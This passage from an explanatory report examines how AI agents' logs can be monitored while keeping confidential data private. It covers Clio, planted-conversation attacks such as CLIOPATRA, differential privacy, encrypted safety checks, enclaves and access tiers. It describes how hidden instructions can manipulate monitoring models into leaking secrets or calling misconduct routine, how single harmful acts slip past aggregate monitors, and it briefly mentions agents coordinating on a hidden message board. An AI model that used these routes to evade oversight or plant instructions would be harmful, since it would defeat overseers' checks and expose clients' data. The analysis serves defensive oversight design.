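The lower score for harmful topics matters most for oversight, because auditors are looking for misconduct. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the models' evasiveness about such topics. The privacy result depends on grading by a model, which was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a bank could afford to repeat one every week.

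### From a pattern to an account

Anthropic's safety staff use a different version of Clio, which omits the minimum cluster size and the privacy check and links each result to the account behind it. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that a small number of authorised staff can see these results. When a cluster looks suspicious, designated reviewers may read the conversations in a secure environment and remove accounts. According to Tamkin and colleagues, Anthropic does not punish anyone automatically because of a cluster.

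In one case, Clio showed many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but reviewers removed the accounts after finding that they were working together to produce spam. A reviewer who read the conversations one at a time would probably have missed the coordination.

Clio can also expose mistakes in other monitors. Tamkin and colleagues compared its clusters with the verdicts of Anthropic's automatic classifiers for harmful content. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit material.

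The assurance that nobody reads the conversations therefore applies only to the research version. This is probably unavoidable, because a safety team that could never identify an account could not act against one. But the bank would have to say which version it runs, and on whose data. Clio's published results left out business customers, and Clio does not cover accounts whose agreements require Anthropic to retain nothing.

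### Outside researchers and Anthropic Insights

Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights, as it announced on 24 August 2026 on the page for its *Clio* (2024). The same summer, Anthropic (2026) reported on a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies of Claude users. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Claude answered the researchers' questions about every conversation, and the researchers received only the resulting categories and counts.

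The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. METR's study is the closest to monitoring agents because it covers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its early results suggest that newer models save users more time.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the procedure. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare the answers with the original conversations. Anthropic's staff then read every cluster description from the real runs before releasing it, and removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of them, including some that described how users had got round Claude's safeguards. When a study turns up misuse, Anthropic passes the aggregated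 results to its safeguards team.

Confidentiality makes mistakes hard to find, because a badly worded question can produce a misleading category and no researcher can open the conversations to check. Anthropic removed all the results of one question from Oxford's data because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled the system. It also warns that Claude will find fault with any conversation if the question requires it to. If the bank asked which rule its agent had broken in each session, it would get an answer for the Alder session even if the agent had broken none.

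Anthropic recommends letting Claude answer "nothing notable" and advises against using the free-form clusters to measure how common a harm is. To measure that, a researcher should define the categories beforehand and count the conversations in each. This is sensible advice for the bank too, but predefined categories lose some of Clio's ability to find problems that nobody thought to ask about.

### Planting conversations to expose one

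Clio's privacy depends on language models following instructions, and an outsider may be able to give them different ones. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested this with an attacker who wants to learn which illness a particular person has discussed with an AI assistant. The attacker knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, and has a list of possible illnesses. He also knows the system's settings, can open a few accounts, and can read the published cluster descriptions.

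The attacker plants conversations that resemble the target's, so that Clio will group them together, and hides instructions in them for the models that write the summaries. If the minimum cluster size is 50, he plants 49. Clio then keeps the cluster only if the target's conversation joins it, and the published description may name the target's illness.

Annamalai and colleagues ran the attack on their own copy of Clio. They wrote 100 synthetic medical conversations and hid each among 1,000 conversations from WildChat. In the most cautious version of the attack, the attacker names an illness only when a description reveals one.

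| Models running the copy of Clio | Targets for whom the attacker named an illness | Share of those answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65 of 100 | 98.4% |
| LLaMA | 20 of 100 | 100% |
| Gemma | 19 of 100 | 100% |
| Claude | 17 of 100 | 100% |

The attack extracted up to 65% of medical histories with nearly 100% precision, but this was against a copy of Clio running on Qwen models. With Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions, it extracted 17%. That is still a serious leak, because the attacker can tell which answers to believe.

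The attack succeeds less often when there are more conversations. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it succeeded for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Clio's last safeguard, a privacy check, approved all 163 descriptions from which the attacker had extracted an illness, and gave more than half of them the top score. It treated age, gender and symptoms as harmless because each was too general to identify anyone, although together they identified the target.

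A variant aimed at programmers recovered secret access keys from 56 of 100 synthetic requests. An offer price is a similar secret, since it is also a short string that matters a great deal to certain readers.

### What the outside audit tested

Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness to Anthropic, which acknowledged the overall risk but questioned how feasible the attack was. It said it was exploring better filtering of private details and tighter access to the system. In the pilot's appendix, Anthropic calls planting conversations possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to act or what the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to survive random sampling and human review.

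Anthropic also commissioned an audit from the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The auditors had two weeks, $1,000 of Claude credit, and the cluster descriptions from the pilot. They could not identify any users, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project by its distinctive phrases. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially.

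Annamalai and colleagues reply that neither the audit nor Anthropic's treatment of the threat rules out their attack. Outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's design in advance and plant conversations to suit it. Annamalai and colleagues believe Clio's privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to insert enough conversations, perhaps millions, and they cite claims that malicious users routinely do this.

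The audit is good evidence that the pilot's published data are safe, but we can learn little from it about attackers who plant conversations, because the auditors started from finished descriptions. Anthropic's point about sampling is stronger than it may look, because if a study draws one conversation in a hundred, the target's conversation has only a 1% chance of being included, no matter how many the attacker plants.

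A bank that monitored its own agents this way would lose much of that protection. It would want to analyse every session, its staff might know when the analysis runs, and the trader could plant sessions just by talking to the agent. The agents also read e-mails and web pages from strangers, so an outsider could use these to get instructions for the monitoring model into the log. Those instructions might cause the model to reveal a deal or describe misconduct as routine work.

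### Adding noise to a count

Exact counts can reveal private information even without any conversation text. Anthropic's appendix gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% medium. If the only other category is high, the remaining conversation must have come from a highly frustrated user. OpenAI's system, as Annamalai and colleagues describe it, sorts conversations under fixed labels and publishes totals across at least 100 users. If a total covered exactly 100 users, an attacker who controlled 99 of the accounts could subtract their own conversations and learn how the other user's were labeled, though nobody has tested this on OpenAI's system.

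Differential privacy prevents such subtraction by adding random noise to each published figure. A procedure M satisfies the definition if the following holds for any two sets of records, x and x′, that differ by one record, and for any group E of possible results:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

This means that adding or removing one record can barely change the probability of any result. The number ε (epsilon) limits this change, and smaller values give more privacy. The number δ (delta) allows for a small chance of exceeding that limit, and is zero in the simplest procedures.

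Suppose the bank publishes how many confidential deals its agents worked on each day. If the exact count rose from 40 to 41 on the morning the agent opened Alder's letter, the trader would know that a deal had begun. The bank therefore adds a random whole number to each count: 0 with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, and so on, with the probability halving at each step.

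| True count | Chance that the bank publishes 39 | 40 | 41 | 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, without Alder | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 41, with Alder | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

In every column, one chance is exactly twice the other, so e^ε = 2 and ε is about 0.69. If the trader had put the chance of a new deal at one in two, the published figure could raise his estimate to two in three at most. The published figure is typically off by about 2, which hardly affects a count of 40.

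The protection weakens as the bank publishes more. If ten such counts all include the Alder deal, the factor can reach 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The protection also depends on what the bank treats as one record. The noise above suits a count of deals, to which the Alder deal adds one. It would add eight to a count of log entries, and with the same noise the factor could reach 256. So a guarantee for each log entry may do little to protect the client.

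### Urania

Differential privacy is harder to apply to descriptions than to numbers, because a random number can't be added to a sentence. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) solves this by allowing only keywords through. Its system groups conversations much as Clio does, but adds noise when calculating each cluster's centre. It then adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters whose noisy size is below a minimum.

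A language model reads a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster and picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent. Another model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone. Planted instructions can therefore change the keywords chosen for their own conversation, but they cannot put an offer price in the description.

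Liu and colleagues prove that the privacy costs of the steps simply add up:

ε = ε(centres) + ε(sizes) + ε(keywords)

The final description reveals nothing more, because it only rewrites a result that is already private. The proof doesn't depend on any language model working well. *SHIP* (2026), which presents a newer method, uses Urania as a baseline and calls it a differentially private version of Clio.

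Urania is less useful than Clio in some respects. Annamalai and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues found a substantial loss on several measures, including how many topics the descriptions covered, even with weak privacy. A fixed list of keywords also describes unexpected behaviour poorly. Noise can push an empty cluster over the minimum size, and the system then picks keywords at random and describes something that never happened.

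The summaries can still read well. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) report in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM …* that evaluators preferred some of Urania's summaries to those of a system without its privacy guarantee. In their own study at Google, they used Urania to sort 2.1 million conversations about images into roughly 800 clusters. They put the total ε for all the statistics at no more than 0.04, so the results could hardly affect anyone's guess about a particular conversation.

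An ε this small requires a lot of data. Even if all of ε were used on a single count, the typical error would be about 35. That hardly matters for a cluster of 5,000 conversations, but it makes the count for a cluster of 20 useless, and a single bank's agents may not produce many large clusters.

Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania, at ε values of 25 and 50. With Claude models, the share of correct answers fell from 100% to 48% at 25 and 65% at 50, but with Qwen models it was still 100% at 50. They chose these high values to compare Urania with Clio's privacy check and do not recommend using them. An ε of 25 allows one record to change the chance of a result by a factor of up to about 72 billion, so any protection at that level comes from luck or from other parts of the design.

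### One harmful act in a large crowd

The guarantee that protects an innocent client also protects a single act of misconduct. Suppose the bank publishes a noisy weekly count of documents that agents sent without approval, and an alarm goes off when the published count reaches 7. If E in the definition is the event that the alarm goes off, sending one document without approval can at most double the chance of an alarm.

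With the noise from the earlier example, the alarm goes off in about 0.5% of weeks with no unapproved e-mails, about 1% of weeks with one, and 96% of weeks with ten. It would almost certainly miss the leak of Alder's offer, which took only one e-mail. A better analysis of the published figure would not make a single act easier to detect than the limit allows, because the limit applies to every possible alarm.

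Clio adds no noise, but it has a similar limitation. Tamkin and colleagues concede that it cannot identify rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

Supporters of aggregate monitoring can reply that totals are meant to guide targeted review. If unapproved e-mails rise from two a week to twenty, the compliance department can ask the key holders to open the entries for those e-mails and leave the rest encrypted. The spam accounts that Clio uncovered show that this can work, and that a pattern may reveal misconduct not visible in any single record.

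This is a good reply for harms that repeat, but it requires somebody to keep the link from the total back to the records. The bank would therefore need a private version of the total for wide circulation and a traceable one for a few reviewers. But a harm that happens only once would never trigger a review. An agent could do the damage by e-mailing Alder's offer price to a rival bidder a single time, and the bank would need to check every outgoing e-mail to stop it.

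### Checking an action without seeing it

*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how a bank could buy such a check from a specialist firm without showing the firm the bank's e-mails. The system, SealCall, uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer. SealCall would check the e-mail to Alder's law firm as follows.

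1. Before the e-mail goes out, a trusted program at the bank collects the task, the proposed e-mail and the relevant history.
2. The program turns them into a list of numbers, 256 in the version that Luo and colleagues timed, and encrypts the list.
3. The specialist firm's server compares the encrypted list with encrypted examples of unsafe actions, 16 in the timed version, and returns 16 encrypted similarity scores.
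4. The bank's program decrypts the scores and takes the highest. If it reaches a set threshold, the program blocks the e-mail.
5. Otherwise it releases exactly the e-mail that it submitted. If the agent has changed the recipient in the meantime, the program requires a new check.

To compare two lists, the server multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. With only two numbers in each list, the e-mail might be (0.6, 0.8) and an unsafe example (0.8, 0.6), which gives 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A second unsafe example, (1, 0), gives 0.6. The highest score is 0.96, so a threshold of 0.9 would block the e-mail.

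Luo and colleagues tested the system on 1,252 recorded tool calls from public benchmarks. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed unsafe calls and false alarms, was 0.840 out of a possible 1, and it wrongly blocked 11% of the safe calls. They also calibrated the system to a stricter limit on false alarms, but it did not stay within that limit on new calls, where it caught 82% of the unsafe calls and blocked 15% of the safe ones.

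Encryption changed none of the 760 decisions that Luo and colleagues compared, and each encrypted comparison took 0.176 seconds. Including preparation but not network delays, a check took about two thirds of a second on average. But logistic regression, a standard statistical method, scored 0.913 on the same inputs and took 0.043 seconds in a separate timing test. Under the stricter calibration, a detector that saw only the tool's name scored 0.846, compared with SealCall's 0.812. Much of the apparent skill may therefore come from some tools being riskier than others.

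SealCall did worst at judging whether the agent had permission, which is the question that matters most in the takeover. Luo and colleagues built 80 scenarios, each with a permitted and a forbidden version in two wordings. They changed details such as the approved recipient but kept the proposed action the same. SealCall did not get all four cases right in any scenario.

The specialist firm could also return false scores, a risk Luo and colleagues set aside by assuming that the firm is curious but follows the procedure. SealCall could help the bank control its agent, but a regulator who suspected the bank would learn nothing from it, because the bank holds the key, decides what to block, and is the only party that sees the verdict.

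### Proving that the log obeys a rule

A regulator can require the bank to prove that its agent followed a rule. With a zero-knowledge proof, which Frankle and colleagues applied to surveillance orders, the bank can do this without revealing anything else. Suppose the rule allows the agent to send a draft only to the recipient the banker approved. The bank wants to prove that entries 6 and 7 name the same recipient without naming the law firm, because the firm's name would point to Alder.

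The proof needs a different kind of commitment from the hash used earlier. The bank gives each possible recipient a number m, draws a random number r for each entry, and logs 2^m × 3^r. As in the threshold decryption example, the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23, and exponents use remainders after division by 11. The law firm is number 4, and the random numbers are 9 for the approval and 3 for the e-mail, so the commitments are 12 and 18.

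1. The auditor divides 12 by 18 and gets 16, because 16 × 18 = 288, which counts as 12. If the recipients match, the powers of 2 cancel out, and 16 must equal 3 to the power of 9 − 3 = 6. Only the bank knows the 6.
2. The bank draws a new secret number, 5, and sends the auditor 3⁵, which counts as 13.
3. The auditor replies with a random challenge, 4.
4. The bank answers with 5 + 4 × 6 = 29, which counts as 7.
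5. The auditor checks that 3⁷ equals 13 × 16⁴. Both count as 2, so he accepts.

If the recipients differed, the bank would not know a suitable exponent and could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance. Its chance of doing so would be one in eleven here and negligible with numbers of realistic size. This assumes that nobody can work out which power of 3 equals 2. Doing that is easy with numbers this small but practically impossible with large ones. The auditor learns nothing about the recipient, because he could have written the same exchange himself by choosing 4 and 7 first and working backwards to 13.

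Longer proofs can cover any rule that a program can check, for example that every e-mail in a month was sent after an approval. The more computation the check involves, the more computing the proof takes. Proving a comparison of times and recipients takes fairly little, but proving that a large language model judged an e-mail to be honest takes far more than running the model does. The method therefore suits precise rules better than questions of judgement.

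As with hashes, the proof covers only what is in the log, and a witness must hold a fingerprint of the commitments. The regulator also has to treat a missing proof as a failure, because a bank that has broken a rule will not send one.

### Checking inside protected hardware

A secure enclave, a protected area of a processor, can run much more complicated checks. It keeps a program and its data encrypted in memory, so even the computer's owner should not be able to read or change them. The processor also signs an attestation, a statement of which program is running, with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The regulator could write a checking program, perhaps with a language model in it, and have the bank run it on the full log. The attestation would show that the bank had not altered the program, and only the verdict would leave the enclave.

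This replaces trust in the bank with trust in the chip maker and the checking program. If the program reads free text, instructions planted in the log can still manipulate it, because the enclave protects the program from the computer's owner but not from the log's contents. The regulator would again need a witness's fingerprint of the log to check that the bank gave the program the real one.

In the autumn of 2025, three studies showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the hardware's protections by putting a small device between the processor and its memory. *Battering RAM*, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a device that cost about $50 to get past the memory encryption of Intel's and AMD's enclaves. *WireTap*, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, extracted an Intel server's attestation key with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Both attacks worked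 on DDR4, an older type of memory. A few weeks later, *TEE.fail*, by largely the same team as *WireTap*, extended this kind of attack to the newer DDR5 and to more recent enclaves from both companies. It also showed how to fake attestations for Nvidia's protected graphics processors, which companies use to run AI models.

Intel and AMD responded that their enclaves were not designed to prevent physical attacks. That is reasonable when a company rents a server from a large cloud provider with guarded buildings and little interest in the company's secrets, but not when the bank is audited on its own computers, because the bank then has the physical access needed for an attack. With a stolen attestation key, the bank could run a program that always reports compliance and sign the verdict as if it came from the regulator's program. The regulator could insist on a server in a custodian's building,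 but a dishonest employee there could use the same $50 device to try to read Alder's offer price.

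## Giving different readers different levels of access

Large banks already employ compliance officers who read secret deal files and risk dismissal or prosecution if they trade on what they learn. People who favour access tiers would apply the same arrangement to the logs of AI agents. They would control who may read a log, how much of it, when and why. The log itself would stay readable, so an investigator could follow a whole morning of an agent's work without needing key holders or zero-knowledge proofs. This approach relies more on permissions, contracts and penalties than on cryptography.

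### Six tiers for the takeover log

The bank in the Alder example might set up these tiers.

| Reader | What the reader sees | Trigger | Time limit | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User outside the deal, such as the trader | His own questions and the agent's replies | Talking to the agent | As long as the bank keeps the conversation | None |
| Deal team | Entries 1 to 7 in full | A place on the Alder deal | Until the deal ends or the person leaves it | Lead banker and compliance |
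| Security staff | Times, tools, errors and data volumes, with code numbers for names | A technical alert | 24 hours | Head of the security shift |
| Internal compliance | Times, approvals and recipients for all eight entries; contents on request | Routine checks; a written reason for contents | None for routine checks; five working days for contents | A second compliance officer, for contents only |
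| Outside auditor | A random sample of entries in full, and the record of who has read the log | The yearly audit or a complaint | Eight weeks | The board's audit committee |
| Regulator | Every entry its request covers, and the record of who has read the log | An examination or investigation | Until the case closes | The regulator's own; the bank cannot refuse |

The deal team doesn't see entry 8, the trader's question, because a banker who saw it might warn him that he had attracted attention. Security staff get no names because they can usually find out why a tool failed without knowing which company the agent was valuing. The regulator's tier is the only one the bank doesn't control, so it needs a legal basis.

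Most software enforces such a table through role-based access. An administrator attaches permissions to a role, such as "Alder deal team", and people have those permissions only while they hold the role. When a banker moves to another deal, removing her from the role ends her access to every entry at once. But a role alone would let any compliance officer open any client's log, so the server should also check the client matter, the stated reason and the date.

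The server can keep one full copy of each entry and produce redacted views of it. For the e-mail in entry 7, security staff would see "10:31, e-mail, one outside recipient, 214 KB, matter 4471". Someone doing a routine compliance check would also see the law firm's name and the approval at 10:25, and only a reader with full access would see the text and the draft offer. The server must remove the hidden fields before sending a view, because a reader could recover fields that are only hidden on screen. It should also change the code numbers regularly. Otherwise an engineer who learned what 4471 stood for could recognise all of Alder's business from then on.

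Under two-person approval, one officer requests the contents of specific log entries, and a second officer, who doesn't report to the first, approves or refuses the request. This works only if the second officer reads the requests. An officer who approves forty a day and has never refused one adds little protection.

### Emergencies and the record of readings

Sometimes there is no time to wait for approval. If the agent starts e-mailing strangers at 11:20 and nobody in compliance answers the phone, emergency access, which hospitals call "breaking the glass", would let the head of the security shift act alone.

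1. She states the emergency and names the agent's session.
2. The server opens the contents of that session, and no other, for one hour.
3. It alerts compliance and the audit committee immediately, and she cannot cancel the alert.
4. On the next working day, somebody outside the security department checks what she opened and decides whether the emergency was real.

Staff will be tempted to use the emergency route whenever ordinary approval is slow. If a third of all log openings go through the emergency route, either approvals take too long or people are avoiding them.

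A separate log should record every reading, refused request and change of permission. Each entry would name the reader and the approver, and give the time, the reason and the log entries opened. The server should write this entry before showing anything, so that a crash or a deliberate power cut cannot leave a reading unrecorded. The people who run the main log should not also run this one.

The log of readings is itself confidential, since a trader who found his own name in it would know that compliance suspected him. Reading it must therefore leave an entry too. These entries can go in the same log, and a witness can hold its fingerprint, so an endless series of logs isn't needed.

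### What the providers sell

Audit products for business customers have parts of this design. Microsoft automatically logs interactions with its Copilot assistants if the customer has auditing switched on. Each record lists the user, the agent, the time and every file or e-mail the agent accessed, with its sensitivity label. It can also show that a file contained planted instructions. It includes only identification numbers for the prompts and replies. For Security Copilot, its assistant for security teams, Microsoft shows the prompts and replies in a separate tool from the activity records.

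Separating activity from content is sensible, though a file name such as "Birch offer draft" would give away the deal by itself.

According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, workspace owners and administrators in ChatGPT's business and education versions can grant access to certain logs, such as those of sign-ins, but only owners can grant access to conversations. Authorised compliance staff can still read a chat that an employee has locked with a PIN.

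Anthropic's *Compliance API* also has one permission for reading a feed of who did what and when, and another for reading Enterprise customers' chats, files and agent sessions, including tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, deleting this content requires another permission, and deletion is immediate and permanent. An auditor's key should not include permission to delete.

Anthropic's list of event types comes closest to a full log of who reads what. The feed records when somebody views a chat or a file, or downloads an export of the audit log. Anthropic also offers administrators a usage report in two versions, one that identifies no employees and one that attributes findings to named people. Administrators can decide who may open the named version, and the feed records views of each version separately.

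Vendors keep records for very different lengths of time. Microsoft keeps Copilot audit logs for 180 days by default, OpenAI keeps compliance logs for 30 days, and Anthropic keeps its activity feed for six years. If the regulator first asked about Birch two months after the takeover, a bank that had relied on OpenAI's copy without downloading it would have no records to provide.

### When the provider's staff read the log

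The bank also needs to know who at the provider can read about Alder. When Microsoft's Customer Lockbox is switched on, a Microsoft engineer needs the customer's approval before seeing the customer's content. The access ends automatically, and the customer can review what the engineer did. A request lapses after 12 hours without an answer, according to Microsoft's *Introduction to Customer Lockbox*. Once the customer approves, the engineer acts within four hours, according to guidance from ASD, Australia's signals intelligence agency. Microsoft also applies Lockbox to Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents.

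Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, which eligible customers can request, notifies customers after staff view their content. Each time an employee views covered content, an event appears within two business days. It gives the time, the department, the message and a reason code, but not the employee's name. Staff may view content to investigate a safety or usage-policy issue, or an incident that affects the customer. A signed, append-only log, still in beta, lets the customer check that nobody has altered the events. Automated safety systems read the content without producing events, so the absence of events shows only that no person has viewed it.

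Anthropic's staff-access notices and its Compliance API cover different customers. Anthropic reports when its staff access content sent through its API, but not content from Enterprise seats. The Compliance API supplies transcripts of Enterprise sessions, but not of work sent with an API key. A bank that built its own agent on Claude through the API would therefore learn when Anthropic's staff read its prompts, but would have to keep its own transcripts. If its bankers used Claude Enterprise, the bank would get transcripts but no notices.

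OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible API customers that the company won't keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing, and that its staff cannot review them. Usercentrics, a privacy-software company, says authorised OpenAI employees may read ChatGPT Enterprise conversations under certain conditions. OpenAI's compliance documentation doesn't mention notifying the customer when this happens.

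Lockbox gives the bank the most control, which is appropriate when an engineer wants to repair something. It would work badly for investigating the bank, because the bank could refuse access. Even a notice two days later might warn dishonest managers that an investigation had begun. Zero retention protects the deal very well, but an auditor who distrusts the bank's log cannot get a copy from the provider.

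### Four levels of assurance

The providers also have secrets that outsiders may need to check. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publishing more information cannot create justified trust in the leading AI companies, because many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They add that companies that check their own work have a poor record in other industries. They want independent experts to get deep, secure access to non-public information and publish conclusions that others can rely on.

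The audit would cover the whole company, because an auditor who examines only its best-known product may miss an internal tool with much wider permissions, or a later change to the product's settings. This matters for agents because one new tool can change what an agent can do without any change to the model.

Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Access | What an auditor might conclude | What could stay hidden |
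|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks of testing through an interface, some internal documents | "We found no sign that this system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack" | Any deliberate concealment; systems the company didn't mention |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the systems' internals, samples of training and testing logs, staff interviews | "We repeated the company's tests, and it followed its own release rules" | Sophisticated fraud; problems outside the samples |
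| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | "The company has carried out no secret training run above the agreed size" | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure, hardware checks, surprise inspections | "The company kept to the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat" | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

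They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make both possible during 2027.

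The levels are for AI developers, but they apply quite well to the bank's log. At the lowest level, an auditor would accept the bank's description of who can open entries. At the next, she would pick some occasions when entries were opened and check that each had been approved. An AAL-3 auditor would watch changes to permissions as they happened, and an AAL-4 auditor would assume that the administrators were lying. An audit report is of little use to the regulator unless the auditor states in it which of these audits she did.

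Brundage and colleagues propose keeping audits secure with a practice used in mergers. Companies negotiating a merger often put sensitive files in a "clean room" open only to a "clean team", whose members take no part in decisions where knowing the contents would create a conflict. Auditors of an AI company could similarly work on its premises or on monitored computers, see only part of the material each, and face penalties for leaks. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should draw the unfavourable conclusion. This rule matters most, because a company could otherwise pass an audit by withholding its worst records.

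Auditors sometimes have information to keep confidential too. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes an evaluation in the summer of 2026 by AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage heads. AVERI tested a Google model inside a secure enclave without showing Google the questions or seeing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. AVERI could not inspect some of Google's code, and Google's own services verified the enclave, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. A regulator might want a similar arrangement to search the bank's log without revealing whom it suspects.

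### Outsiders inside the AI companies

After the July attack on Hugging Face, three outside reviewers spent six days at OpenAI reading agents' records. From about 1,300 transcripts they reconstructed the message board that the agents had used, according to MINT Research. They could hardly have done this from totals or verdicts. But an agreed scope can restrict a reader as much as a missing permission, and the scope agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. Apollo Research, another evaluator, wants outsiders to examine that too.

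In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, ANI reported. Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press's description of the accord lists internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but no right to read agents' logs. Working inside Anthropic's office doesn't give an evaluator that right either, so the value of the September promises depends on the access terms.

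Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. MINT Research reports that from 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries.

### The precedent of the cockpit voice recorder

Airliners carry a recorder that captures everything the pilots say to each other, including private conversation. American law bars the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, from releasing the recording to the public, but the board publishes the relevant parts of a transcript. Under its own rules, the aviation regulator doesn't use the recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences. A court can order the recording disclosed to the parties in a lawsuit if the published transcript isn't enough for a fair trial, but it must restrict what they do with it.

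These protections are meant to keep pilots talking freely and investigators informed, but people still dispute their limits. After an Air Canada jet crashed short of the runway at Halifax in 2015, passengers sued and asked for the recording, and Canada's Transportation Safety Board objected. In 2022, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order giving the recording to the parties on confidential terms, because the interest in a fair trial outweighed the protection.

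People also dispute how long cockpit recordings should be. When a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the two-hour recorder overwrote the relevant sound before anyone saved it. Congress then required 25-hour recorders, although pilots' unions have long worried about what else people might do with longer recordings.

The bank could usefully copy the limits on use. The bankers who instruct an agent need reassurance to speak freely, even though the agent doesn't. If managers could search the log for slow or tactless employees, staff would take their sensitive questions elsewhere. The bank could let compliance staff open the trader's conversation to investigate a leak, but forbid anyone to use the conversation in his yearly appraisal.

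The precedent is a rather weak model for the bank's internal tiers, though, because accident investigators don't work for the airline and they take possession of the recorder. Compliance officers work for the bank, so the bank is still investigating itself when they open the log. The regulator's tier is closer to the precedent if the regulator can get the log without the bank's help.

### Who can change the permissions

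Access tiers restrict only people who cannot change or bypass them. A database administrator at the bank could give himself the compliance role or copy the readable log straight from the disk, and the head of the bank could order him to do either. Anthropic's product has a similar weakness, because only the customer's primary owner can turn the Compliance API on or off for an Enterprise organisation, according to Anthropic. While it is off, the feed records no ordinary activity, and nobody can recover that activity later.

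Supporters of tiers can point out that that product's feed still records when the owner switches it off, and that staff-access events continue regardless. The bank could apply the same idea more widely by sending every permission change to an outside witness before it takes effect. It could also require two departments to agree to each change and bar the people who manage permissions from reading the log. An administrator could then still cheat, but he would need help and would probably leave evidence.

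The reply works against a curious administrator, but less well against the bank's leadership, which can replace the heads of both departments. It also doesn't stop someone from reading a copy of the disk. The bank would do better to combine tiers with escrowed encryption for the few fields that could move a share price, such as Birch's name and the offer, so that changing a permission isn't enough to read them. Tiers also can't stop an authorised reader from misusing what he reads.

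### Auditors with reasons not to look

The outside auditor in the table has the opposite problem, in that she may have every permission she needs and still avoid using it. If the bank pays her and can hire someone else next year, she could lose the client by searching the Alder log thoroughly. Brundage and colleagues say that making an auditor's fee independent of her findings isn't enough, since she may still expect those findings to affect whether she gets future work. They also report that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

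They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company, impose waiting periods on people who move between auditor and company, and limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. Elsewhere, that limit is typically 10% or 15% of yearly fees. They concede that it may be hard to meet because there are so few frontier AI companies to audit. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor. They would also have a public body inspect the auditors, as the United States has done for financial auditors since the Enron scandal.

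MINT Research reports that Brundage has suggested pooling the industry's money, or a system in which companies "can pay but not select" their auditors. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free model credits from several of the companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Credits make AVERI much less dependent on these companies than fees would, though a company could still withdraw them after an unwelcome report.

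Having the regulator assign the auditor while the bank pays seems the most practical of these remedies for the bank. The regulator could also choose the sample. If one opening in a thousand lacked a proper approval, an auditor who checked 100 would have only about a 10% chance of finding one, so an auditor who preferred to find nothing could keep the sample small. The regulator could detect this from the log of readings, which would show how many entries the auditor had opened before she signed her report.

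## The case for recording and keeping less

If the bank had never copied Alder's letter of engagement into its log, no administrator could steal it from there and no auditor could trade on it. Some engineers, privacy lawyers and companies conclude that encryption, escrow and permissions only reduce a risk that the bank could largely avoid by keeping less.

### Why a log is a hazard

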